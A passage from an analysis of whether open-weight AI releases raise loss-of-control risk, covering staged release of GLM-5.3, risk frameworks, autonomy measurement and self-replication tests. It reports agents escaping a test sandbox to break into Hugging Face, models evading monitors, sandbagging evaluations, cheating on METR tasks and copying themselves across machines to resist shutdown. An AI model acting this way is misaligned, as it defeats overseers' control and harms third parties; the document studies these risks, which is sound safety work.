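The fourth objection is that there are options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access, with more openness for models shown to be safer. Most models would stay open to everyone. For a frontier model above a defined safety threshold that still offered clear scientific benefit, credentialed researchers could apply to download the weights under security rules, much as they do for medical records from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that prevents them from copying the weights. AI safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

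This approach softens the consequences of a threshold but does not remove the need for one, since a developer with three tiers must still set at least two boundaries. Özcan and colleagues also place the burden of proof differently from the signatories of the July letter. They would open a model only when credible evidence showed that its risks could be mitigated, and they accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

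They also describe why developers need common standards. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 carried potentially high risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks, was free to download. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the models may not have been equally dangerous, but nobody could compare their risks without a shared test.

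### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.AI tried a staged release of GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on one exploitation test, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 but still well behind the best closed models. Customers could use a hosted version, while vetted security partners got the sensitive cyber features. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, which co-wrote Z.AI's risk framework, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds.

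Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Users may run and modify the model and sell services based on it. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), only organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion need a security review before offering it as a hosted service. The model's page, *GLM-5.3*, has since shown about 410,000 downloads in a month.

Commey's model gives a way to judge whether two weeks was long enough. Let d be the rate at which selected defenders turn early access into working protection, s the attackers' substitution rate, and w the length of the window in years. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public is

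d ÷ (d + s) × (1 − e^(−(d + s) × w))

In Commey's baseline, defenders take nearly five months on average and attackers just over a year, so a two-week window succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. If defenders took two weeks on average, it would succeed about 62 per cent of the time. He therefore recommends tying a window to results, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a date. Z.AI reported that its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but that figure does not show how many the maintainers had fixed by 28 August.

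### Would staging work for autonomy?

In cybersecurity, delaying publication can have a lasting benefit because any flaws that defenders fix in that time stay fixed. There is no comparable list of flaws to fix for self-sustaining agents. The nearest equivalent is better checks by cloud and payment companies, but these would take more than two weeks to set up and would need constant upkeep. If those companies did not use the delay to improve their checks, it would only postpone the danger.

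Staging is more useful for gathering evidence. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for agents trying to get accounts or computing power without being asked to. Testers would still need to try a maliciously fine-tuned version, because the hosted model keeps its refusals. Most importantly, the developer must be willing to cancel publication, since staging provides no protection after release if the weights are published whatever the results.

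GLM-5.3 shows how easily a staged release can miss the risks of autonomy. Z.AI designed the model for long jobs, and its score on SWE-Marathon, a test of extended software work, rose from 19.4 to 42.5 between versions. Z.AI gave cybersecurity as its reason for the delay, but *GLM-5.3* lists results only for coding, agentic work and cyber skills, with none for resource acquisition or replication. The licence offers little protection, because an agent without an owner could use a small hosting company that the review requirement does not cover.

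Verified downloads and sandboxes could do more if the developer treated them as a final stage. Researchers could study a self-sustaining model without its weights becoming public, although every copy they held would add some risk of a leak. The developer would still need a test for which models stop at that stage, and for self-sustaining models that test would be an autonomy threshold.

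## Does open release make loss of control more likely?

An autonomy threshold for open weights is worth having only if publishing a model makes loss of control more likely than keeping it closed. Tse and colleagues left loss of control off the list of risks in their November 2026 framework because they saw "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it more likely, but they say they will add it if that changes. However, much of the rest of their framework supports the conclusion that open release does increase the risk.

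### Four dimensions and an autonomous agent

Tse and colleagues set a risk threshold by weighing four factors together. They focus mainly on misuse, but each factor also applies to an agent that can run without an operator.

| Dimension | What it covers | For a self-sustaining agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where the model runs, under what rules and with what oversight | Any rented server or private machine, with or without someone watching |
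| Threat source | The people, faults or behaviours that could trigger harm | Profit-seekers, experimenters and careless users, and the agent's own pursuit of its goal |
| Enabling capability | What a well-resourced outsider could get the model to do by training it further | Earning money, obtaining computing power, starting again after a host closes an account |
| Societal resilience | How well a society withstands harm and recovers from it | Checks by cloud and payment firms, and defenders with capable models of their own |

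A model crosses the threshold when the first three outpace what the society can absorb, so the same model could be acceptable one year and unacceptable another. Tse and colleagues also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower capability than a closed one. An open model's developer can't control where it runs, and a release reaches every kind of user at once, from people who copy published workarounds to teams with resources like the developer's own.

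None of that reasoning is specific to weapons. Publishing an autonomous model would reduce control over the environment it operates in and widen the range of people who might run it, just as publishing a model that knows virology would. It could either raise or lower resilience. The framework fits autonomy less well mainly because its four types of actor are all people, although its definition of a threat source includes a misaligned model. Applied consistently, the four dimensions imply a lower autonomy threshold for open models than for closed ones.

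The three zones also cover loss of control. In the green zone, the risk must be broadly acceptable for modified versions as well as for the original model. In the yellow zone, it is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting sites take measures. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release because the model has crossed a red line. According to a footnote, the red lines come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, and they cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

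This is consistent, since a danger can justify stopping a release even if openness doesn't make it worse. But the list of risks doesn't prompt developers to test a maliciously fine-tuned version for autonomy, and without that test they may not know whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### The lead of closed models

Closed models reach each level of capability first, which is one reason to doubt that open release matters much. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag on a common index of benchmark scores. For each major open model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, which came out on 1 December 2026.

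Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the time, was 64 days behind closed models when it was released on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the leading open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models, which roughly agrees with the July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute.

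The blogger Scott Alexander relies on this lead, which he puts at about six months, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He describes himself as neutral on open weights. He argues that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so amateurs with open models aren't about to ruin something the big companies have under control. If the companies did learn to align their models while open ones stayed dangerous, the closed models would have those months to warn people and prepare a defence, and they would remain stronger afterwards.

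The lead may be longer than Raschka's figures suggest, because companies can keep a model private for some time before releasing it. But his index measures general capability, and no comparable measure exists for resource acquisition or replication. A lead also helps only if the leading company notices a problem and tells others promptly. OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests how long that can take.

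### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it did not intend to release. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were trying to solve the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers, though nobody had told them to attack the company. According to Greenblatt's summary of an outside investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board.

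OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

- **8 May:** During a training run, an agent tried and failed to get past its network restrictions. Others succeeded later that month.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cyber test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- **8 July:** Agents in a new round of tests reached the public internet.
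- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- **19–20 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its part publicly.

People who doubt that open release raises the risk of loss of control can point out that no open-weight model took part in the attack. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It says the protections in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Keeping weights closed doesn't prevent loss of control if the company holding them fails to contain its own tests.

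Open models also helped the victim. Hugging Face ran its analysis on GLM-5.2 after hosted models refused, and finished in hours instead of the usual days. According to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems and begun reconstructing it with open models by the time OpenAI got in touch.

The aftermath supports the other side. OpenAI could contain the agents within about a day of noticing them because they all ran on computers it controlled. It kept records of what they had done and could change how it trained their successors. It could also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises to form an independent view of the models' behaviour. If somebody had launched the same agents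 from downloaded weights, there might have been no records to inspect, and other people could have gone on running the same model.

This advantage was smaller than it should have been. OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it began, when Hugging Face had already stopped the intruders itself. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. It disclosed the incident publicly 74 days after the failed attempt of 8 May, which is longer than the 64 days Kimi K3.1 Pro took to match a closed model. The comparison is rough, because Raschka counts from a closed model's public release and OpenAI never released the research model. Still, much of a six-month warning period could pass before anyone outside the company heard about the danger.

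The incident is better evidence of how well companies contain closed agents than of the risks of open release. It also wasn't the lasting loss of control that an autonomy threshold is meant to prevent, because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers throughout.

### Accepting open release while fearing takeover

Some people who worry mainly about AI taking control from humans still don't oppose open weights. Alexander, for example, thinks governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after the first one, so campaigners should use their limited influence on dangers that give no early warning. Criminals who hacked companies with open models would cause visible damage, and he thinks governments would respond long before the internet collapsed.

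He expects the same of bioterrorism. AI would double an attacker's effectiveness before multiplying it by a thousand, and a small AI-assisted attack would be enough to alarm governments. He admits that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no attack between those two points. A superintelligent AI, by contrast, would hide its intentions until it was ready, so people would have to prepare in advance.

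This argument is weaker for an autonomous open-weight agent. An early agent might be clumsy enough to serve as a warning, and governments might then ban further releases, but the ban would not remove the copies already in circulation. Alexander himself says open weights cannot be permanently aligned, and doubts that they are sustainable in the long run.

Someone could also fear AI takeover and think that open release makes it less likely. Researchers outside the companies can study an open model's internal workings, train it however they like and examine versions that don't refuse requests. The public sees what current AI can do and may take the larger danger more seriously. A person with this view could even accept releases that help amateurs make biological weapons, despite the expected deaths. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so if such models raised the yearly chance of a comparable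 pandemic by a third of a percentage point, they would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average.

Anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover at, say, 30 per cent might think this trade-off worthwhile. Cutting the chance of human extinction by only a hundredth of a percentage point would save about 800,000 lives on average, or eight years' worth of those deaths. But nobody can measure the reduction, or be sure there is one. Open release also helps outsiders build more capable models, and it can reveal training advances to a developer's competitors.

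The benefits of open release are smaller if researchers can get what they need in other ways. Much of their work doesn't need the largest models, so a developer could publish a small model and withhold a more dangerous one. Companies could also give outside researchers deeper access to closed models.

Even if the argument is right, it covers only models below a certain level of capability. Once a model can greatly speed up AI research, or is capable of ARA, releasing it openly adds directly to the danger that openness was supposed to reduce. Someone who accepts open release now for these reasons can therefore support an autonomy threshold set above current models.

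### How publication could raise the risk

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) breaks the risk into three factors: a motive that differs from what people intended, the capability to act on it, and the ability to evade monitoring. It scores each factor with a set of tests and multiplies the results, so a low score on any one keeps the total down.

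They applied this to 13 models, ten of them open-weight, and compared the scores with how often each model failed in 400 simulated cases. A failure meant the agent completed a harmful objective and the monitor missed it. The correlation was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Capability alone didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini was more prone to failure because it was better at evading the monitor.

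These results don't show that open models are worse, since Gemini is closed. The same team also chose the behaviours used in both the scores and the simulations, which probably makes the match look better than it would be elsewhere. But the three factors help show what publication changes.

The developer of a hosted model uses training to try to limit its motive to escape control, and monitors what it does. Someone who downloads the weights can give the model a new motive through instructions or further training, and can run it as an agent without a monitor, in which case it needs no skill at evasion.

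Suppose a hosted model scores 0.2 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.3 for evasion, which multiply to 0.048. If the weights are released, a deployer could raise the motive score to 0.6 and run the model without monitoring, which has the same effect as an evasion score of 1. The product is then 0.48, ten times higher, although the model is no more capable. The scores are invented and their product isn't a probability. The example only illustrates that open release can weaken two protections at once.

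CBS News quotes Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, as saying that every open-weight model already has a version without refusals. Removing refusals makes a model more likely to obey an instruction to keep itself running, though it doesn't give the model a motive of its own.

The number of deployers matters too, because one careless person among thousands may be enough to cause a loss of control. A popular hosted model also has millions of users who can give it bad instructions, so open release differs in who can see the result and stop it. Tse and colleagues make a similar point about accidents. If many applications share an open model with a hidden flaw, such as an ability to game monitoring after deployment, the developer can publish a correction but can't make anyone install it.

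They also report that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model might therefore underperform on purpose and be wrongly judged to be below an autonomy threshold. A developer who discovered the mistake could restrict a closed model, but not one whose weights had already been released.

The effect of all these mechanisms depends on whether the agent can keep itself running. If it stops when its user's credit runs out, extra deployers and missing monitors mostly add to ordinary accidents and misuse. If it can support itself, they make it more likely that somebody releases an agent that nobody can stop. It is therefore reasonable to think that open release does not make loss of control more likely for most models published so far, but this is a poor assumption for more autonomous ones.

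### Why missing evidence is weak evidence

Missing evidence counts strongly against a claim only if the evidence would probably have turned up by now. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that open release makes loss of control substantially more likely. They also think that if it does, there was a 10 per cent chance of a documented case by now, and that if it doesn't, there would be none. Finding no case should then lower their estimate only from 50 to 47 per cent. If they had put the chance of a documented case at 80 per cent instead of 10, finding none should lower their estimate to 17 per cent.

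There are several reasons to think the real figure is nearer to 10 than to 80. Huang and colleagues point out that loss of control becomes fully observable only after people can no longer contain the system. Open models capable enough to be worrying are also recent. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for only a month when Raschka measured its lag.

Incidents involving open models are also harder to identify. Even with a full log of the attackers' actions, Hugging Face did not know whether they were using a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI, which had run the agents, provided the answer. If a stranger had been running an open model on private machines, the case might have stayed unexplained. Lists of known incidents will therefore overrepresent closed models, though nobody knows by how much.

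After an incident, METR wants information including which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder. The developer of an open model would have its training records, but whoever ran the agent would have any evidence that had been kept about the incident itself.

The lack of evidence still carries some weight, because cloud companies and security firms have reasons to look for strange automated customers, and a large population of self-sustaining agents would be hard to miss. Developers also shouldn't have to disprove every imaginable danger before publishing a useful model. But Tse and colleagues list biological misuse without requiring an actual disaster, accepting worst-case tests based on malicious fine-tuning instead. Loss of control should be held to the same standard,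 under which the lack of evidence mainly reflects a lack of testing.

### What would settle it

The most direct test would compare the same model in two settings. One version would run as a hosted service with refusals, monitoring and spending limits. The other would run as outsiders might run it, with further training, a good scaffold and no monitor. Testers would give both the same long tasks in a contained environment, count how often each tried to obtain resources or keep running without permission, and measure how long it took to shut down every copy. If the results were similar, Tse and colleagues would have good grounds for leaving loss of control out, but a large gap would provide the evidence they say is missing.

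This experiment would need models that are at least close to sustaining themselves, since a weak agent might fail in both versions and make open release look harmless. We would also learn little from it about how many real deployers would behave recklessly or how well cloud companies would respond.

Only events outside the laboratory could answer those questions. If an open-weight agent kept paying for its own computing after its owner had tried to stop it, that would be strong evidence that publication adds to the risk, especially if a hosted agent in a similar position had been shut down quickly. If demonstrably capable open agents were widely available for several years, and suppliers looked for ownerless ones but found none that lasted, that would be good evidence that publication adds little. But a developer has to publish the models to collect this second kind of evidence, and it can't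 take them back if the result is bad.

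## Can autonomy be measured well enough to set a limit?

If tests could measure a model's autonomy reliably, developers could find out what it would do in other people's hands before releasing it. Researchers have mostly studied time horizons, the length of task an agent can finish alone. They have done less work on whether agents can copy themselves, and very little on whether agents can earn money and pay for their own computing, the ability an agent without an operator would need most.

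### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff check the runs for cheating and fit a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and wrote the curve as

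log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, α reflects the agent's general ability, and β measures how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer.

At a 50 per cent chance of success, the left-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). Suppose α is 4.2, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes. The agent's 50 per cent horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon is about 26 minutes. A two-hour release threshold would therefore apply to this agent if horizons were measured at 50 per cent success, but not at 80 per cent.

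A time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long an agent can keep working. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may spend well under an hour on a task that takes a person two hours. The people METR times are new to each task, like a freelancer or new employee, and an experienced colleague would often be quicker.

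Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent trying to support itself could stick to the kinds of job it always finishes, so its average success rate might understate how well it would do.

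### How fast horizons grow

When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster, with a doubling time of four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do unaided doubled at least every eight months.

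The rate affects how long a threshold lasts. If a developer set a limit at four times the current best horizon, models would reach it in 14 months at the older rate and in eight at the newer one.

Some critics think progress on benchmarks exaggerates progress on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares METR's chart with figures OpenAI has published on its staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the horizon on that work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks because a computer has to mark them. This is a serious objection to using horizons to forecast when AI will do whole jobs, but a weaker one to using them as a warning, because an agent looking for income could choose neat tasks too.

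### Why the scale fails at the top

METR's method only works if the agent fails some of the tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, the fitted curve crosses 50 per cent success beyond the longest tasks, where there is little data to fix its position. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

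METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed how unreliable time-horizon measurements could be. In June METR put the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate is lower if those runs count as failures and higher if they count as successes. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. If the release threshold were 16 hours, the way cheating was counted would determine whether the model exceeded it.

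It is unclear whether an autonomy threshold should count cheating toward an agent's time horizon or discard it. An agent that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have shown that it can get around obstacles, which would help it survive on its own. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test. Testers could keep this information by reporting cheating separately.

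Estimates below 16 hours are uncertain too. The time people take on the tasks varies so much that correcting for the noise might reduce the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, METR estimated in March 2026, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. A 16-hour horizon might therefore be about 11 hours, or as little as six and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 per cent of the tasks lack valid human times, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar work, even by accident.

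Nguyen and Fithian also tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the length of a task doubles. They found that tasks lasting two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the assumption held fairly well, which is some reassurance for thresholds set in hours. But METR had few tasks longer than a day, so nobody knows whether the assumption holds for tasks of that length.

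METR has responded by adding harder tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its latest tests of public models. The paper's full title includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on tasks whose results a computer could check, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of them useful.

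### What a horizon leaves out

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude. A METR note of January 2026 reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 16-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on these tasks. Opening accounts on ordinary websites often requires this kind of computer use. The same note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

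A long horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent could support itself. A short horizon is better evidence that it couldn't, because an agent that can't finish an hour of technical work would probably struggle to keep servers running. But an agent with a short horizon might still support itself, since some ways of making money, such as publishing large numbers of blog posts, need little technical skill.

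Few open-weight models have measured time horizons. METR added DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking to its tracker during 2025. As of August 2026, the tracker's latest log entry was from May, and the log listed no further open-weight models. METR says it has limited capacity and does not aim for a complete record. To test an open model, its staff must also find a company that runs the model correctly and will not keep METR's private tasks.

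In December 2025, UK AISI used METR's figures to estimate that open models were about eight months behind closed ones on time horizons, twice their lag on a general index of benchmarks. It suggested that open models might struggle more with long tasks, or that their developers might focus on popular benchmarks. If time horizons double every four months, an eight-month lag would give the best open model about a quarter of the best closed model's horizon. This is a rough estimate for open models in general, and a developer could not use it to judge a particular model.

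### Four tests of replication

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which made AI replication widely known. The team told agents built on two open-weight models to start a running copy of themselves on the same machine. Each agent had ten attempts with no human help. The agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded nine times, and the one built on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B succeeded five times. In one failed attempt, an agent shut down the program running its own model because it suspected a conflict.

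Pan and colleagues showed that ordinary open models could set up a copy of themselves, which is only one part of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Their paper's title claims more than the experiment supports. The agents started on a machine that had the files they needed and enough hardware for two copies. They did not have to find a computer, pay for it, or keep the copy running if someone tried to shut it down.

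UK AISI's RepliBench covers more of what ARA requires. Its tasks include passing financial services' identity checks, buying computing power from a cloud provider, obtaining weights, installing a copy and keeping access to the machine it runs on. AISI reports results for 11 of its 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and two frontier models exceeded 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified, and that an agent in the real world would also have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

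AISI scores the tasks separately, so an average of 60 per cent does not mean that an agent would complete the whole process 60 per cent of the time. An agent with one attempt at each of four independent stages, and a 60 per cent chance of passing each, would finish about 13 per cent of the time. Retries would raise that figure, but an agent that always failed one stage would never finish.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would replicate under pressure without being told to. They ran each agent as a service on a simulated computer cluster, told it to keep the service available, and had an automated process repeatedly shrink the service. An agent succeeded if it set up a new, separate copy that the process did not affect. Of 21 model variants, 14 never succeeded. The other seven succeeded in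 10 to 70 per cent of attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 reached 50 per cent.

This setting was easier than the real world in one important way, because the agents already had permission to start services on the cluster. All the models dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have drawn out the models' full ability. The scores also don't separate ability from willingness. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on V3, never succeeded, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse when it had more time to think. Models that reason more may have been less able to escape or less willing to multiply.

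An earlier edition of the Shanghai report (2025) used results like these to sort models into zones for self-replication, with most in green, a few reasoning models in yellow and none in red. A developer with such zones could at least say which result would stop a release, but a model's zone is only as reliable as the test used to assign it.

Of the four studies, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026 by the research organisation Palisade, came closest to testing an unaided agent. Palisade gave agents a single instruction to break into a deliberately insecure server and install a working copy of a model there. The results exclude runs in which the agent refused. The open-weight Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts (33 per cent), the larger Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 47 (19 per cent), and Qwen3.5-35B in none of 25.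 Among closed models, GPT-5.4 also reached 33 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent. The closed models had to copy Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of three more machines on different continents in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. Each copy ran independently, so shutting down the original would not have stopped the others.

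The researchers had supplied all the machines, though. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences that companies normally use, and the agents knew where to find it. Each also had the specialised chips and storage that a language model needs, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues did not test whether the agents could find machines that are both suitable and vulnerable, which they think is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

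| Test | What the agent had to do | Success rate | What testers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Start a copy on its own machine | 90 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, 50 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B | The machine, spare hardware and all the files |
| UK AISI, 2023 to 2025 | Complete 11 separate tasks | Under 5 per cent in early 2023, over 60 per cent by mid-2025 | Simplified versions of real services |
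| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Move its service out of reach of an automated shutdown | 0 to 70 per cent across 21 model variants | A cluster and permission to use it |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Break into a server and install a working copy | 0 to 33 per cent for open models, 0 to 81 per cent for closed ones | An insecure server with suitable hardware, and its location |

Two models appear in both the Fudan and Shanghai tests. Qwen2.5-72B copied itself in nine of ten attempts at Fudan. It never completed the Shanghai task, although it often started extra instances of its service that did not solve the problem. Llama-3.1-70B copied itself in five of ten attempts at Fudan and also never completed the Shanghai task. A developer who quoted only one of these tests could describe either model as a proven self-replicator or as harmless. The two teams tested for different things, but a threshold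 that refers to "self-replication" without naming the test would let the developer choose which result to use.

Low success rates are also less reassuring if an agent can try again. At 19 per cent per attempt, an agent would have about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts would not be independent, and defenders might notice the early failures. But a cut-off of, say, 50 per cent per attempt would be far too lenient for an unmonitored agent.

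### Money, accounts and computing power

Replication tests mostly give the agent computing power, so they provide little evidence of whether it could pay for its own. In 2023 METR supplied ready-made accounts for most tasks because agents were so poor at opening them. RepliBench shows that agents have since improved at this, at least in simulation. In the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models did better on simplified tasks for obtaining money and computing power than on installing copies and keeping them running.

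These results do not show that agents have nearly solved resource acquisition. A simulated identity check does not adapt to a wave of suspicious customers as a bank would, and an agent that buys a server with testers' money has not had to earn it. AISI sensibly withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how realistic the tasks are.

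Earning money is the least understood part. Agents did badly in the freelance test described earlier, and METR's time horizons add little evidence. According to the January note, the price of a job on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs, did not predict whether a model could do it. The benchmark also supplies the jobs, whereas a real freelancer has to find clients, persuade them to pay and deal with complaints.

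The income an agent would need to keep running is easier to estimate. According to Air and colleagues, the smaller Qwen models run on a single chip that costs one to two dollars an hour to rent. A copy running all day would have to earn $24 to $48 to cover its chip, plus the cost of other tools and failed work. Many people earn that much online, but there is no good evidence that an agent could do so month after month while clients, banks and hosts reacted to it.

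None of the four replication tests followed an agent from earning its first income to paying the next month's bill. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because an agent that can copy itself but not pay for the copies will soon run out of places to put them, unless it steals computing power. Air and colleagues showed that theft is at least conceivable against badly defended machines, but they stopped the chain after three further machines and did not test how long the copies would last once an owner noticed.

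What an agent can do also depends on the tools other people build. AISI examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI models to financial services and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new ones let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. A model that could not move money when it was released might be able to a few months later with the same weights.

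### Gains after release

A test before release measures a model with the scaffold and training that testers had at the time, but users can keep improving both for years. According to AISI, in late 2024 the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised success on a standard set of software problems by almost 40 per cent over the best model with a basic scaffold. New models with a basic scaffold usually failed to match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has narrowed recently, but AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark has become too easy.

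The Palisade results suggest that replication rates may have room to rise with better scaffolds or fine-tuning. Air and colleagues used general-purpose scaffolds, did not tune them for any open-weight model and did not fine-tune the models. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the server in 64 per cent of its attempts but finished with a working copy in only 19 per cent. Much of that drop came when one agent handed the work to another. The researchers attribute most failures after that point to the agent running out of working memory or to slow file transfers, not to a lack of ability.

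A better scaffold might fix problems like these. Claude Opus 4.6 finished the copy in 83 per cent of the runs in which it took control. If a new scaffold made Qwen3.5-122B equally reliable at that stage, its overall success rate would rise from 19 to about 53 per cent with no change to its weights. Nobody has shown that a scaffold could do this, and part of the difference surely comes from the models themselves. But the possibility makes a score just below a cut-off a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

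The evidence on fine-tuning is thinner. OpenAI expected it to add little to the autonomy of gpt-oss but did not test this. AISI found that small open models trained specifically to persuade people could rival much larger ones at persuasion. Fine-tuning may add less to replication, which relies on general technical skills that developers have already trained hard. But it would certainly reduce refusals, which kept Qwen3.5-122B from attempting the Palisade task in 77 of its 124 runs. Counting those runs as failures would lower its success rate from 19 to 7 per cent. The higher figure is the relevant one for open weights, because users can remove the refusals.

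A developer also cannot rely on a test of last year's model to clear this year's, even when the two are the same size. Qwen3.5-35B had a success rate of zero, while Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of parameters, succeeded 13 per cent of the time. Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent between May 2025 and February 2026.

### When a model recognises the test

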